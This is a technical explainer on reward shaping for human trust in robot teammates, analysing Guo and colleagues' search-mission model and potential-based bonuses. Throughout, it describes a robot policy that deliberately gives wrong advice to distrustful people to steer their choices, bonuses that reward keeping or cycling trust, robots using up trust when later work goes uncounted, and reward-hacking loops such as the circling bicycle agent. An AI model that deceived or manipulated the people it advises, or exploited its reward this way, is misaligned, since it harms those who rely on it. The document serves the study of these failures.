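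Their preferred version adds the trust estimate to the reward only when the estimate is below 0.5. Taken literally, this gives the robot 0.49 per round for a trust estimate of 0.49 and nothing for 0.51, so it can reward keeping the person slightly distrustful. This robot was much less likely to use reverse psychology when the opponent was cheating, which would have exposed it. But when trust was low, the teammate was right only 42% of the time, compared with 53% when the advice was random.

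A gains-only bonus, which rewards increases in trust but doesn't penalize decreases, gives the robot a reason to lose trust, because it can earn the bonus again by regaining that trust. In the two-level example, a robot that already has the person's full trust earns no more of the bonus until it loses some trust and wins it back.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case of this mistake. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives a similar example of a soccer robot that earns a reward for touching the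 ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Klassen illustrates the bicycle problem with a cyclist who moves along a row of four positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the end gives 100. If every forward move earns an extra 3, a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1. With no discounting, the cyclist can repeat this forever and collect more than the goal gives. If the positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still adds 3 but a step back subtracts 3, so the round trip gives −2, the same as with no bonus.

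In the experience-based model, a robot can also collect a larger bonus by failing first. Suppose α = 90 and β = 10, so that trust is 0.9, and the robot receives a bonus of 100 times each increase in trust, with no penalty for decreases. Four successes in a row bring a discounted bonus of 2.5. One failure followed by three successes brings 4.1, because each success raises trust more after the failure has lowered it to 0.75.

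The 2021 bonus that Guo and colleagues designed also rewards only gains in trust, but it is less open to exploitation through deliberate failure. At a given site, the bonus is the same for every gain, however small. In their model, every success raises trust, so a robot that fails on purpose just misses one bonus. The bonus instead distorts the robot's choices by favouring advice that is more likely to prove right.

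The discounted difference penalizes losses of trust as well as rewarding gains. A single step can still bring a positive reward, such as the 9 for regaining trust in the two-level example. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the theorem rules out a net gain from going round a loop, but not a reward along the way. In the example, the 9 comes one round after a penalty of 10 for losing trust, so the pair is worth −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9, the same as the robot would have received over those two rounds by keeping the person's trust.

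**The plain difference.** It is tempting to leave out the discount factor and simply reward the change in potential. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, remarks that people sometimes do this in practice. If γ is 1, the two forms are identical. If γ is below 1, a little algebra shows what the plain difference adds:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is the potential-based bonus, which does not change the optimal policy. The other part is a level bonus. At γ = 0.9, it equals one tenth of the potential in every round, and in the two-level example it makes keeping trust worth 10 more than losing it for good. A designer who rewards the change in trust and uses a discount factor therefore also rewards the level of trust, probably without meaning to.

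### Does a bonus have to take this form?

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse result that, for any bonus of another form, some combination of dynamics (how actions change the state) and task reward exists for which the optimum changes. Such a bonus may therefore lead to a worse policy unless the designer can assume something more about the task.

Suppose that two routes from the same state earn total bonuses that differ by 4, and that the task reward favours the route with the smaller bonus by 2. The robot takes that route without the bonus and the other route with it. To prevent such a change whatever the task reward, every route from a given state must earn the same total bonus. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that a bonus with this property must be potential-based. They compare it to a force such as gravity, where the energy needed to get from one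 point to another doesn't depend on the path.

A flat bonus passes this test, although it doesn't look like a difference of potentials. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 10 per round comes from setting the potential to −100 in every state, since 0.9 × (−100) − (−100) = 10.

The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics. Any state might follow any other, so a single success might turn nearly complete trust into nearly complete distrust. Jenner and colleagues showed that even when such jumps are ruled out, often no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Their version allows the designer to know that some transitions are impossible, and requires only that, whenever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. An unending version of the search mission meets that condition, because either recommendation could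 turn out right or wrong.

The converse, however, applies only to a bonus that has to be safe for a whole range of tasks, and a designer usually has one task in mind. At a site with a threat probability of 0.06 and a trusting person, recommending no gear has the lower expected cost and is also more likely to raise trust. In a mission made up only of such choices, rewarding trust would leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task. Bahrpeyma also describes a method that starts from an arbitrary bonus and corrects it at each step, so that actions that are worse for the task remain worse. The method relies on the robot's running estimates of how good each action is, and on training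 settling on a stable policy.

A bonus can telescope and still change the best policy if its potential depends on the robot's action as well as on the state. Murphy presents such potentials as a valid and more flexible extension. But suppose a designer tries to encourage honesty by assigning a potential of 10 to honest advice and 0 to misleading advice. Everything cancels except the first potential, so the total bonus is −10 if the robot's first piece of advice is honest and 0 if it is misleading, which penalises honesty. Bahrpeyma adds that such a potential is sound only if it guides how the robot selects its actions instead of entering the reward.

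### How large can a harmless bonus be?

A bonus of the wrong form can still be too small to matter. Write J(π) for the expected task reward of a policy π and B(π) for its expected total bonus, both discounted. Let π* be a task-optimal policy and π any policy that isn't task-optimal. With the bonus included, π* is ahead of π by

[J(π*) − J(π)] − [B(π) − B(π*)]

The first bracket is what π loses on the task, and the second is what it gains in bonus. Suppose the best policy earns g more task reward than the next best. If the bonus differs by less than g between any two policies, the expression is always positive, and the robot loses no task reward. To be policy-preserving in the strict sense, the bonus must also add the same amount to all the task-optimal policies, because otherwise it breaks ties between them.

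In the two-level example, the level bonus can favour one policy over another by up to 100, the gains-only bonus by up to 47.4 and the plain difference by up to 10. The plain difference can never favour a policy by more than the distance between the highest and lowest potential. It therefore leaves the best policy unchanged if that distance is smaller than the gap, while the potential-based bonus does so even when there is no gap.

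In the one-site search mission, the condition fails at a threat probability of 0.48 and holds at 0.49. At 0.48, recommending gear lowers the expected cost by only 0.64, while Guo and colleagues' 2021 bonus favours advising against gear by 1.21, so the bonus changes the advice. At 0.49, the difference in expected cost is 1.57 and the difference in bonus is only 0.60, so the bonus doesn't change the advice.

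This is hard to use as a guarantee. To know the gap, a designer must already have solved the task without the bonus, and could then simply give the robot the solution. The gap may also be very small. In the search mission, the threat probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and close to 0.473 the two recommendations are almost equally good for the task. Guo and colleagues' bonus would therefore have changed the advice at some threat probabilities, however small they had made it.

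The same expression limits how much task reward the robot can lose. If π is optimal with the bonus included, π* can't have a higher total reward than π, so the loss in task reward is at most B(π) − B(π*). A small bonus may change the policy, but the robot can't lose more task reward than it gains in bonus. Guo and colleagues (2023) use this reasoning to limit the loss from a trust bonus.

### A bonus that preserves the policy preserves the manipulation

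The theorem holds whatever the task-optimal policy is. In the search mission under the reverse-psychology model, that policy includes misleading a distrustful person, so adding a policy-preserving bonus does not remove the misleading advice.

In an unending version of that mission with α = 50 and β = 100, trust is one third. The threat probability is 0.06, and the potential is again 100 times expected trust. Counting only this site, wrong advice again has an expected cost 12.81 lower than correct advice. A success would raise trust to 0.375 and a failure would lower it to 0.294. Since correct advice succeeds 94% of the time and wrong advice 6%, the bonus at this site favours correct advice by an average of 6.41.

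At the next site, a robot that gave correct advice starts with a potential that is higher by an average of 7.12, and the bonus formula subtracts this amount. Discounted by 0.9, the subtraction is 6.41, which cancels the robot's earlier advantage. Making the potential ten times larger would raise both the advantage and the discounted subtraction to 64.1, so they would still cancel. No potential, however heavily weighted, can make this robot honest if honesty isn't already optimal for the task.

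So a potential-based bonus can't fix manipulation, at least in a task that never ends. When every task-optimal policy is manipulative, any bonus that stops the manipulation has to move the robot to a policy with a lower task reward. The 2021 bonus did make the robot more honest towards distrustful people, but it could do so only because it didn't preserve the task-optimal policy. Being more honest lowered the robot's task reward by 65 points, though that reward includes no penalty for deception.

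The one exception is a tie between choices. For example, if trust is exactly 0.5 at the last site of a mission, correct and wrong advice have the same expected cost under the reverse-psychology model. A very small reward for the level of trust would then make the robot choose correct advice without any performance loss. A strictly policy-preserving bonus can't do this, because it has to leave both choices optimal.

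Guo and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that they want the robot's policy to change, and that they will accept some loss of task reward for this. They still chose the potential-based form. It can change the policy in their case because their missions last a fixed number of rounds, so the final potential doesn't vanish.

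## What happens to the guarantee when the mission ends?

When a mission ends after a fixed number of steps, a potential-based trust bonus can change which policy is best, because the robot keeps a reward for the trust that remains at the end. In an unending task, later bonus terms eventually cancel the reward given for trust, but a fixed-length mission ends before the last of that reward is cancelled.

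### What the robot keeps

The discounted bonuses still cancel in pairs, as in the proof for unending tasks, which leaves only the last potential and the first:

total reward with bonus = total task reward + γᴺΦ(s_N+1) − Φ(s₁)

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, used this identity to explain why the guarantee can fail. Φ(s₁) is the same whatever the robot does, but the robot's actions help determine the state in which the mission ends. With the bonus, the robot maximises the expected task reward plus γᴺ times the expected final potential. If the potential rises with trust, the bonus in effect rewards the robot once, for trust at the end of the mission, regardless of how trust rose and fell before then.

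The bonus for final trust can be small. In the 15-site search mission, if the potential is 100 times expected trust and the person starts with α = 50 and β = 100, ending with nine successes instead of eight raises final trust from 0.351 to 0.389. That increase is worth about 0.8 when discounted to the first site, since γ¹⁵ is about 0.206. Wrong advice at a first site with a threat probability of 0.06 lowers the expected cost there by 12.81, so the bonus would rarely make honest advice the better choice at the start.

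The same success counts for more near the end of the mission, because discounting shrinks the costs of later sites while the reward for success stays the same. That reward is worth about 3.4 relative to the costs at the fifteenth site. Guo and colleagues' 2021 bonus has the opposite pattern, because it shrinks from site to site.

### Setting the final potential to zero

Grześ gives an example in which the bonus reverses the choice between two goals, both of which end the task. The agent starts in a state with a potential of 0. One goal has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse goal when γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 900 and 109.

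The fix is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the run ends. The two goals are then worth 0 and 100 again. In general, the middle term of the identity disappears, and every policy's total differs from its task reward by the same −Φ(s₁).

The potential needs to be zero only when a run ends. In the search mission, a trust level of 0.6 could have a potential of 60 after site 14 and 0 after site 15. The potential then depends on both trust and the site number, so the robot's state must include both. If every mission had the same length, any other constant final potential would also work. If lengths vary, a final potential of C adds γᴺC to the return of a mission of length N, and a positive C rewards the robot for finishing early.

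Grześ had earlier proposed a different rule in a 2010 thesis, which was to give no bonus on the final step. The two rules are not equivalent, because the final bonus contains the deduction that cancels the robot's earlier bonuses. Without that deduction, the robot keeps a reward for the trust it had just before the last step.

The three-site run from the previous section, with the same potential, shows the difference. The table gives the total discounted bonus under each rule.

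| Rule at the end | Right, wrong, right | Wrong three times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the final potential | −20.6 | −32.0 | 11.3 |
| Give no bonus on the last step | −17.2 | −24.0 | 6.9 |
| Set the final potential to zero | −66.7 | −66.7 | 0 |

Under the zero rule, the better-trusted robot loses 49.5 at the last step and the other robot loses 42.6. The difference of 6.9 equals the lead the better-trusted robot gained over the first two sites.

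Ng and colleagues required that a robot receive no bonus for anything it does after reaching a goal. Grześ points out that this requirement does not set the potential of the goal itself, which is used to calculate the bonus for the step into the goal.

The zero rule can have side effects while the robot is learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained simulated agents to cross a grid where touching lava ended the run. Their potentials rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, so ending a run anywhere brought a positive bonus. With a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into lava halfway across earned about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The total bonus was the same for every run that ended in lava or at the goal, so dying was never the best policy. But agents with this potential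 died more than twice as often early in training.

A positive trust potential would have the opposite effect, because ending the mission brings a large deduction. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such deductions can steer a learner away from ending a run. A robot in the search mission can't delay the end, because the mission always lasts 15 sites, but one that could might do so during training.

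### One round of the search mission

The effect on honesty is easiest to see in a mission with a single site. Suppose the threat probability is 0.06, the person follows the reverse-psychology model, and the designer keeps the final potential, choosing it so that a success earns ε more bonus than a failure. Guo and colleagues did not publish this case, but the calculation here uses their costs and their model of the person.

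Without the bonus, correct advice is better than wrong advice by (2t − 1) × 38.42, where t is expected trust. Correct advice succeeds with a probability of 0.94 and wrong advice with a probability of 0.06, so the bonus adds 0.88ε in favour of correct advice. The total advantage is

(2t − 1) × 38.42 + 0.88ε

The robot switches to giving wrong advice where this falls below zero, at t = 0.5 − 0.88ε/76.84. The last column of the table gives the largest performance loss at any level of trust.

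| Bonus for a success | Robot gives wrong advice if trust is below | Largest performance loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 26.4 |
| above 43.7 | never | 38.4 |
| any size, final potential set to zero | 0.50 | 0 |

At ε = 30, the robot is honest with a person whose trust is one third, even though honesty raises the expected cost by 12.81. It still misleads a person whose trust is 0.1, because honesty would raise the expected cost by 30.7 and the bonus would offset only 26.4 of that. When ε is above about 43.7, the bonus makes honesty worthwhile at every level of trust.

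Setting the final potential to zero removes this effect. The bonus is then −Φ(s₁) after either recommendation, so the switch returns to 0.5 however large the potential was. In this mission, the designer can't have both the guarantee and a robot that is honest with distrustful people, because the term that produces the honesty also breaks the guarantee.

### What counts as an ending?

Suppose a robot searches five sites with one person and then five with another, and the task reward counts all ten. The mission continues through the handover. If the bonus formula is applied across it too, the formula subtracts the potential of the first person's trust and adds the discounted potential of the second person's, and the intermediate terms cancel as usual. The potential needs to be zero only after the tenth site.

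But a designer might restart the bonus with each new person, for instance because the software keeps a separate record for each user. The robot then keeps the bonus for whatever trust the first person has at the handover. With a potential of 100 times trust, leaving that person's trust at 0.7 instead of 0.5 adds 0.9⁵ × 20, or about 11.8, to the robot's return, even if the two never work together again.

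Programs often learn from short runs cut off at a time limit, even when the real task has no fixed end. Researchers disagree about what the potential should be at the cut-off. Grześ sets it to zero. Müller and Kudenko do too, reasoning that the formula normally subtracts each potential at the next step and that a cut-off removes that step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to zero only in lava and at the goal, and keep the last state's potential when time runs out.

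The choice depends on how the learning program handles the cut-off. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish a time limit that is part of the task from one used only to organise training. In the second case, they add an estimate of the reward that would have followed had the run continued. With this method, a simulated one-legged robot trained on runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

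With a trust bonus, that estimate already includes the later deduction. The future reward from a state is lower by Φ of that state than it would be without the bonus, provided the estimate is accurate. This gives four combinations, with the following amounts left over in the robot's total, apart from the constant −Φ(s₁):

| Potential at the cut-off | Program adds an estimate of later reward | Program treats the cut-off as the end |
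|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0 | +γᴺΦ(last state) |
| Set to zero | −γᴺΦ(last state) | 0 |

Both rules can be right, but setting the potential to zero at the cut-off while also adding an estimate of later reward deducts the potential twice. This penalises the robot for having the person's trust when the run stops. Treating the cut-off as the end of the mission and setting the potential to zero leaves no trust term, but the robot learns the best policy for a short mission instead of the longer one.

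Khabibullaev and Dandekar's runs lasted up to 324 steps with γ = 0.99, so even an uncorrected error would have been at most about 4% of the largest potential. In a trust mission cut off after 15 sites with γ = 0.9, the error could be 21%.

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) keep the final potential on purpose in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, which studies tasks whose only reward comes from reaching a goal. Under the zero rule, all runs from the same start that miss the goal have the same total reward, so the totals don't show which run came closest. Cipollone and colleagues therefore train two learners on the same experience. One receives the bonus, keeps the final potential and chooses the actions during training. The other learns from the task reward alone and supplies the final policy. A designer could do the same with trust, letting the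 bonus influence what the robot tries during training but not its final policy.

Suppose the robot's reward covers 15 sites, but the same person will work with it again next week. Setting the final potential to zero preserves the best policy for those 15 sites, and that policy may include using up the person's trust at the end, because the reward doesn't count next week's work.

Pardo and colleagues give a simple example of this kind of behaviour. An agent can stay where it is and receive no reward, or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and −1 at every later step. If the task stops at a known time, the best policy is to wait and jump on the last step. A robot that gains by misleading a person at the fifteenth site is in the same position if the consequences come after it stops counting rewards.

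Here the task reward leaves out the later work, so Pardo and colleagues' correction for unfinished runs applies. It adds γᴺ times the task reward expected after the last state. A retained trust bonus can replace this amount only if its potential resembles the real value of trust in later missions, apart from a constant.

In the search mission, 100 times trust is a poor substitute. Suppose one more site follows, with a threat probability of 0.06. Under the reverse-psychology model, its expected cost is 19.92 whether trust is 0.2 or 0.8, because the person is equally predictable at both levels, yet the potential is 60 points higher at 0.8. Under the disuse model, raising trust from 0.2 to 0.8 does help, but it lowers the cost at that site by only about 1.4 if the prior intelligence is accurate, and by about 9.2 if the intelligence wrongly puts the threat probability at 0.4. Several later sites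 would justify a larger reward for trust, but its size should depend on what the team will gain at those sites.

### Do longer missions solve the problem?

If the potential is fixed and bounded, the retained term shrinks as the mission gets longer. With potentials between 0 and 100 and γ = 0.9, it can shift the difference in reward between two policies by at most 20.6 points after 15 sites, 0.97 after 44 and 0.52 after 50. If the best policy earns at least 1 point more task reward than any other, it stays best in missions of 44 or more sites. Without discounting (γ = 1), the term doesn't shrink.

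Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove a related result for a task with no natural end that a program has to cut off after H steps. Let g be the gap in total task reward between the best policy and the second best, Φ_max the highest potential, and R the largest reward in one step, with all rewards and potentials at least 0. The best policy for the unending task stays best if

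γᴴ × (Φ_max + R/(1 − γ)) < g

The second term in the brackets covers the task reward that the cut-off leaves out. Costs in the search mission range from 6 to 110, so adding 110 to every reward makes the lowest reward 0 and the highest 104. With potentials up to 100, the bracket equals 1,140. A gap of 1 point then requires 67 sites, and a gap of 0.01 requires 111.

This result helps less in the search mission, where the two recommendations can be almost equally good. There may then be no smallest gap between them, and no finite mission length that guarantees exactly the same policy. The possible performance loss still shrinks as the mission gets longer, because it can't exceed the largest difference in the retained term.

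Canonaco and colleagues also show that the cut-off doesn't change the ranking of policies that all reach the goal in time. This result doesn't usually apply to trust missions, because the person's trust at the end depends on how the robot behaved.

A longer mission also doesn't help if the designer scales up the potential to match. Multiplying the potential by 1/γᴺ cancels the discount on the final term. At γ = 0.9, this factor is about 4.9 for 15 sites and 194 for 50, and the same final trust adds the same reward in both missions. Guo and colleagues multiply their 2023 potential by this factor but also divide it by the number of sites, so each extra success adds less reward in a longer mission. The difference in reward between a mission with all successes and one with all failures stays the same.

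## What does the published trust-shaping method make the robot optimise?

The published method makes the robot maximise its task reward plus a bonus for the share of its recommendations that prove correct. Guo and colleagues (2023) describe the method as a potential-based reward for gaining trust. The two descriptions are equivalent because the mission has a fixed length, the robot keeps the final potential, and in their model only the robot's successes and failures change trust.

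### Changing the policy at a limited cost

Guo and colleagues start from the problem that a robot often loses people's trust when it maximises task reward, but does its job worse when it maximises trust. They want to change the task-optimal policy without losing more than a preset amount of task reward, ε.

The trust-shaping method models the problem as a two-player Markov game, in which both players choose an action at every step and the state changes partly in response. In the search mission, the robot's action is its recommendation, the person's action is to wear the gear or go without, and the state is the pair (α, β). Both players have the same task reward.

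The person follows the reverse-psychology model and doesn't try to outguess the robot. The robot knows that model, so it can calculate how likely each outcome is after each recommendation. This reduces the game to an ordinary planning problem for the robot alone, so the discounted bonuses cancel as they did in the previous section.

### The theorem and its proof

Let π* be a task-optimal policy and π′ a policy that is optimal with the potential-based bonus. By Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper, if the expected final potentials under π* and π′ differ by at most γ⁻ᴺε, the performance loss from following π′ is at most ε.

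The finite-mission identity gives a short proof. Write J for a policy's expected task reward and E[Φ] for its expected final potential. Every policy's total with the bonus is J + γᴺE[Φ], minus the same starting potential. Since π′ is optimal for that total,

J(π′) + γᴺE′[Φ] ≥ J(π*) + γᴺE*[Φ]

where E′ and E* are the expectations under the two policies. Rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ γᴺ(E′[Φ] − E*[Φ]) ≤ γᴺ × γ⁻ᴺε = ε

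A designer needs to know both policies to check this condition directly. A corollary gives a sufficient condition on the potential alone, which is that Φ varies by at most γ⁻ᴺε across all the states in which the mission can end.

That is easy to check in the experience-based trust model. After N sites with S successes, α has grown by w_s × S and β by w_f × (N − S). The mission can therefore end in only N + 1 states, one for each possible number of successes. With 15 sites and γ = 0.9, γ⁻ᴺ is about 4.86, so a limit of ε = 30 allows the final potentials to vary by about 146.

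### Choosing the potential

The corollary limits the size of the potential but not its shape. Guo and colleagues mention that a designer can encourage trust by requiring the bonus to be at least zero when trust rises and negative when it falls. A variant does the same for movement towards a target level of trust. For the search mission, they instead maximise the gap between the bonus for a success and the bonus for a failure.

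They consider only linear potentials, Φ = aα + bβ. A success raises such a potential by a·w_s and a failure changes it by b·w_f, so the gap between the two bonuses is γ(a·w_s − b·w_f). Over the whole mission, the final potential after N successes differs from the one after N failures by N times a·w_s − b·w_f. The design problem is then a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to maximise and the limits on it are linear:

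maximise a·w_s − b·w_f, keeping it between −γ⁻ᴺε/N and γ⁻ᴺε/N

The maximum is the upper limit, γ⁻ᴺε/N. Many pairs of a and b reach it, so Guo and colleagues set b to zero, which gives

Φ = γ⁻ᴺεα / (N·w_s)

Setting b to zero doesn't affect the robot's behaviour, because every pair that reaches the limit adds the same amount to the final potential for each success and so leads to the same optimal policies.

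### What the simulations found

Guo and colleagues solved the game for four values of ε, including 0, 30 and 300. For each value, they mapped the robot's best advice at the first site over a range of starting α and β. The robot's estimate of the threat probability at that site was 0.06, so the correct advice was to go without gear.

With ε = 0, the advice reversed roughly where α = β, as it had in the 2021 paper. With ε = 30, the robot also gave correct advice to some people on the distrustful side of that line. With ε = 300, the region of correct advice was the largest of the four and covered most of the map. The loss of task reward stayed within ε each time.

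The larger values of ε also made people's trust more valuable to the team, because honest advice helps the team more when people believe it. At this first site, honest advice has an expected cost of 16.1 if trust is 0.9 and 46.8 if trust is 0.1.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the robot gains trust with minimal loss on the task, but the bound can't support that conclusion at ε = 300. The published costs imply that the worse choice of gear loses 38.42 more than the better one at the first site and, if threat probabilities are uniform, an average of 23.3 more at each later site. With γ = 0.9, a robot that somehow brought about the worse choice every time would lose about 200 on average over 15 sites, and less than 250 on average however long the mission. A limit of 300 therefore doesn't restrict the average loss. A limit of 30 would restrict it to about 15% of the possible loss over 15 sites.

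The results are also maps of optimal advice and expected value. They show that the robot is honest with more people, but not how far trust rises over a mission. The study had no human participants, and the simulated person always followed the reverse-psychology model.

### The bonus is a payment for correct advice

Guo and colleagues don't substitute their chosen potential back into the finite-mission identity, but doing so shows what the robot is optimising. If the robot makes S correct recommendations, α ends at α₁ + w_s × S, where α₁ is its starting value. The discounted final potential is then

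γᴺΦ(final state) = εα₁/(N·w_s) + ε × S/N

The first term is the same whatever the robot does, and so is the starting potential that the identity subtracts. This derivation therefore gives

expected total with bonus = expected task reward + ε × expected share of correct recommendations + a constant

The share of correct recommendations lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can gain more than ε from the bonus. The robot never gives up more task reward than it gains in bonus, so it loses at most ε of task reward.

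This form also gives a tighter bound, because the loss can't exceed ε times the increase in the expected share of correct recommendations. A robot that went from 4 to 11 correct recommendations out of 15 would lose at most 0.47ε. In the previous section's one-site mission, which is the method with N = 1, the share rises from 0.06 to 0.94. The largest loss at ε = 30 was 26.4, which equals the bound of 0.88 × 30. In longer missions with uniform threat probabilities, any policy is right between a quarter and three quarters of the time on average, so the average loss is at most ε/2.

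The robot may mislead a person even when the loss from being honest is less than ε. In the one-site mission, being honest with a person whose trust is one third causes a loss of 12.81. If the designer sets ε = 13, that loss is within the limit, but the bonus is only 0.88 × 13 = 11.44 higher for honesty, so the robot still misleads the person. It becomes honest only when ε is above about 14.6. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives a sufficient condition for a small loss, not a necessary one. A potential larger than the theorem allows might also cause very little loss, for instance if the person ignores a robot they distrust.

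Each correct recommendation adds ε/N to the total, discounted to the first site, wherever in the mission it comes, so a later success is worth more relative to the costs at its own site. The table shows this relative worth for 15 sites, along with the level of trust below which wrong advice is still better at a site with a threat probability of 0.06. The table counts only the cost and the bonus at that site.

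| Site | Value of a correct recommendation, ε = 30 | Wrong advice better if trust is below | Value of a correct recommendation, ε = 300 | Wrong advice better if trust is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 20.0 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 0.45 | 41.8 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 8.7 | 0.40 | 87.4 | never |

At ε = 300, planning ahead should make the robot more honest at the first site than the table shows, because the robot will be honest at the last sites anyway, and being honest there will lose it less reward if the person already trusts it.

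The bonus doesn't depend on the trust weights w_s and w_f or on the person's current trust, so one more correct recommendation adds the same reward whether or not the person already trusts the robot. A designer could discard the potential, give the robot a reward of ε/(N·γᵏ⁻¹) for a correct recommendation at site k, and get the same optimal policies. The robot would still need its model of trust to predict whether the person will comply, but not to calculate the bonus.

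Like the 2021 bonus, this reward term slightly raises the threat probability at which the robot switches to recommending gear. With a fully trusting person, and counting only the current site, a limit of ε = 300 raises this threshold from 0.473 to 0.481 at the first site and to 0.491 at the fifteenth. The change affects few sites, and the two choices are almost equally good at those sites, so most of the loss should come from the robot being honest with people who do the opposite of what it recommends.

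Guo and colleagues also list their use of linear potentials as a limitation and suggest trying other forms. In their model, the mission can end in only N + 1 states, so any potential based on α and β, linear or not, amounts to a reward that depends on the number of correct recommendations. Another form would change only how much reward each correct recommendation adds. A linear potential adds the same amount for each one, while a potential proportional to expected trust would add about twice as much for the fifteenth as for the first if the person starts with α = 50 and β = 100.

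All this assumes that only performance changes trust. In the experiment reported in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, performance had the largest effect, but an apology after a failure partly restored trust, more in the robot's communication than in its competence. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* also models trust as depending on both the robot's performance and what it says after a failure. If a designer extended the model so that an apology raised α by w_s, the same potential would reward an apology as much as a correct recommendation.

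### Why low-trust starts look better, and why a success can earn a negative bonus

Guo and colleagues noticed that, oddly, the total value with the bonus increased with ε for missions that began with low trust. At ε = 300, these missions had higher values than those that began with high trust. They suggest this happens because the bonus becomes large enough to dominate the total and low-trust states seem to offer more opportunity to earn it.

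Their first reason is right, but the second is misleading, because a correct recommendation adds ε/N from any starting point. The difference comes from the constant in the formula above, which is

−(γ⁻ᴺ − 1)εα₁/(N·w_s)

The total includes the starting potential, which the identity subtracts, and it becomes more negative as α₁ grows. For 15 sites, w_s = 10 and ε = 300, each extra unit of α₁ lowers the total by about 7.7. Starting at α₁ = 100 instead of 50 lowers it by 386, which is more than the whole range of possible task losses.

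The constant doesn't depend on β₁, so it penalises a large α₁ rather than high trust. A person with α₁ = 50 and β₁ = 25 has an expected trust of 0.67, and a person with α₁ = 100 and β₁ = 200 has an expected trust of 0.33. The constant is 386 higher for the more trusting person. It can't affect the robot's choices during a mission, because the robot doesn't control the starting state. It would do harm only if someone used values that include it to decide which people the robot should work with.

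The same subtraction can make the bonus for a success negative. With the chosen potential, the bonus after a success is proportional to γw_s − (1 − γ)α. At γ = 0.9, this is negative when α exceeds 9w_s, which is 90 when w_s = 10. A mission with initial values α = 100 and β = 50 starts above this threshold, so every correct recommendation receives a negative bonus.

The robot still prefers to be right, because the bonus is more negative when it is wrong. The table gives the bonus at the first of 15 sites, with ε = 30, for the published potential and for another solution of the same linear program. In that other solution, a is zero and the potential falls as β rises.

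| Potential | Bonus after a success | Bonus after a failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with α (published) | −0.97 | −9.71 | 8.74 |
| Falls as β rises | 2.43 | −6.31 | 8.74 |

Here the second potential, unlike the published one, also satisfies the condition that Guo and colleagues first proposed, that the bonus be at least zero when trust rises and negative when it falls. The choice between the two makes no difference for a robot that computes its optimal policy, as theirs does, but the second is easier to read.

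The difference of 8.74 is more than a success at the first site is worth. Because a success raises the potential, later deductions remove 6.74 of it, after discounting, over the remaining 14 sites. This leaves 2.00, or ε/N.

### Is the method really potential-based?

The bonus has exactly the form that Ng and colleagues studied in 1999, so the label correctly describes the formula. But the label can lead readers to expect the 1999 guarantee to hold, and the method works only because that guarantee fails when the mission ends.

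Work on reward shaping generally treats the leftover term as a defect. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a paper on bonuses that encourage a program to explore, describes the final potential as a threat to optimality. Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential won't satisfy the required condition at the end of an episode unless the designer imposes it. Cipollone and colleagues keep the term on purpose, but only to speed up learning, while Guo and colleagues keep it to change the final policy.

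The 2021 bonus also rewards correct advice, and over this mission's 15 sites it adds up to at most about 77 after discounting. By the same argument, it can't reduce the robot's discounted task reward by more than about 77 points, so a loss bound in this mission doesn't require the potential-based form either. The 2023 method lets the designer choose the bound and spreads the bonus evenly over the mission.

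The form gives a bound on the loss that carries over to other models of trust. The total bonus depends only on where the mission starts and ends, so a designer can find this bound without working out every path that trust might take in between.

### Later work

Later studies build trust into a robot's reward or planning, but none described here tests the 2023 bonus on people. In *Optimising Human Trust in Robots*, Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025) combined a mathematical trust model with reinforcement learning in two simulated games, Frozen Lake and Battleship. They report better task performance and less risk of trust becoming too low or too high. Jafari Meimandi's 2024 dissertation, *Human-Agent Teaming*, used predicted trust to adjust the reward of a program that plays a cooperative cooking game. The program did better than one that ignored trust, but its partners were programs standing in for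 human players.

The closest evidence from people comes from members of the same research group. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) had 24 students carry out three simulated search missions of 40 sites each. A recommendation system advised them whether to send in an armoured robot, which protected them but took extra time. There was no trust bonus. The system kept its own fixed priorities between health and time, learned the person's priorities without adopting them, or learned and adopted them.

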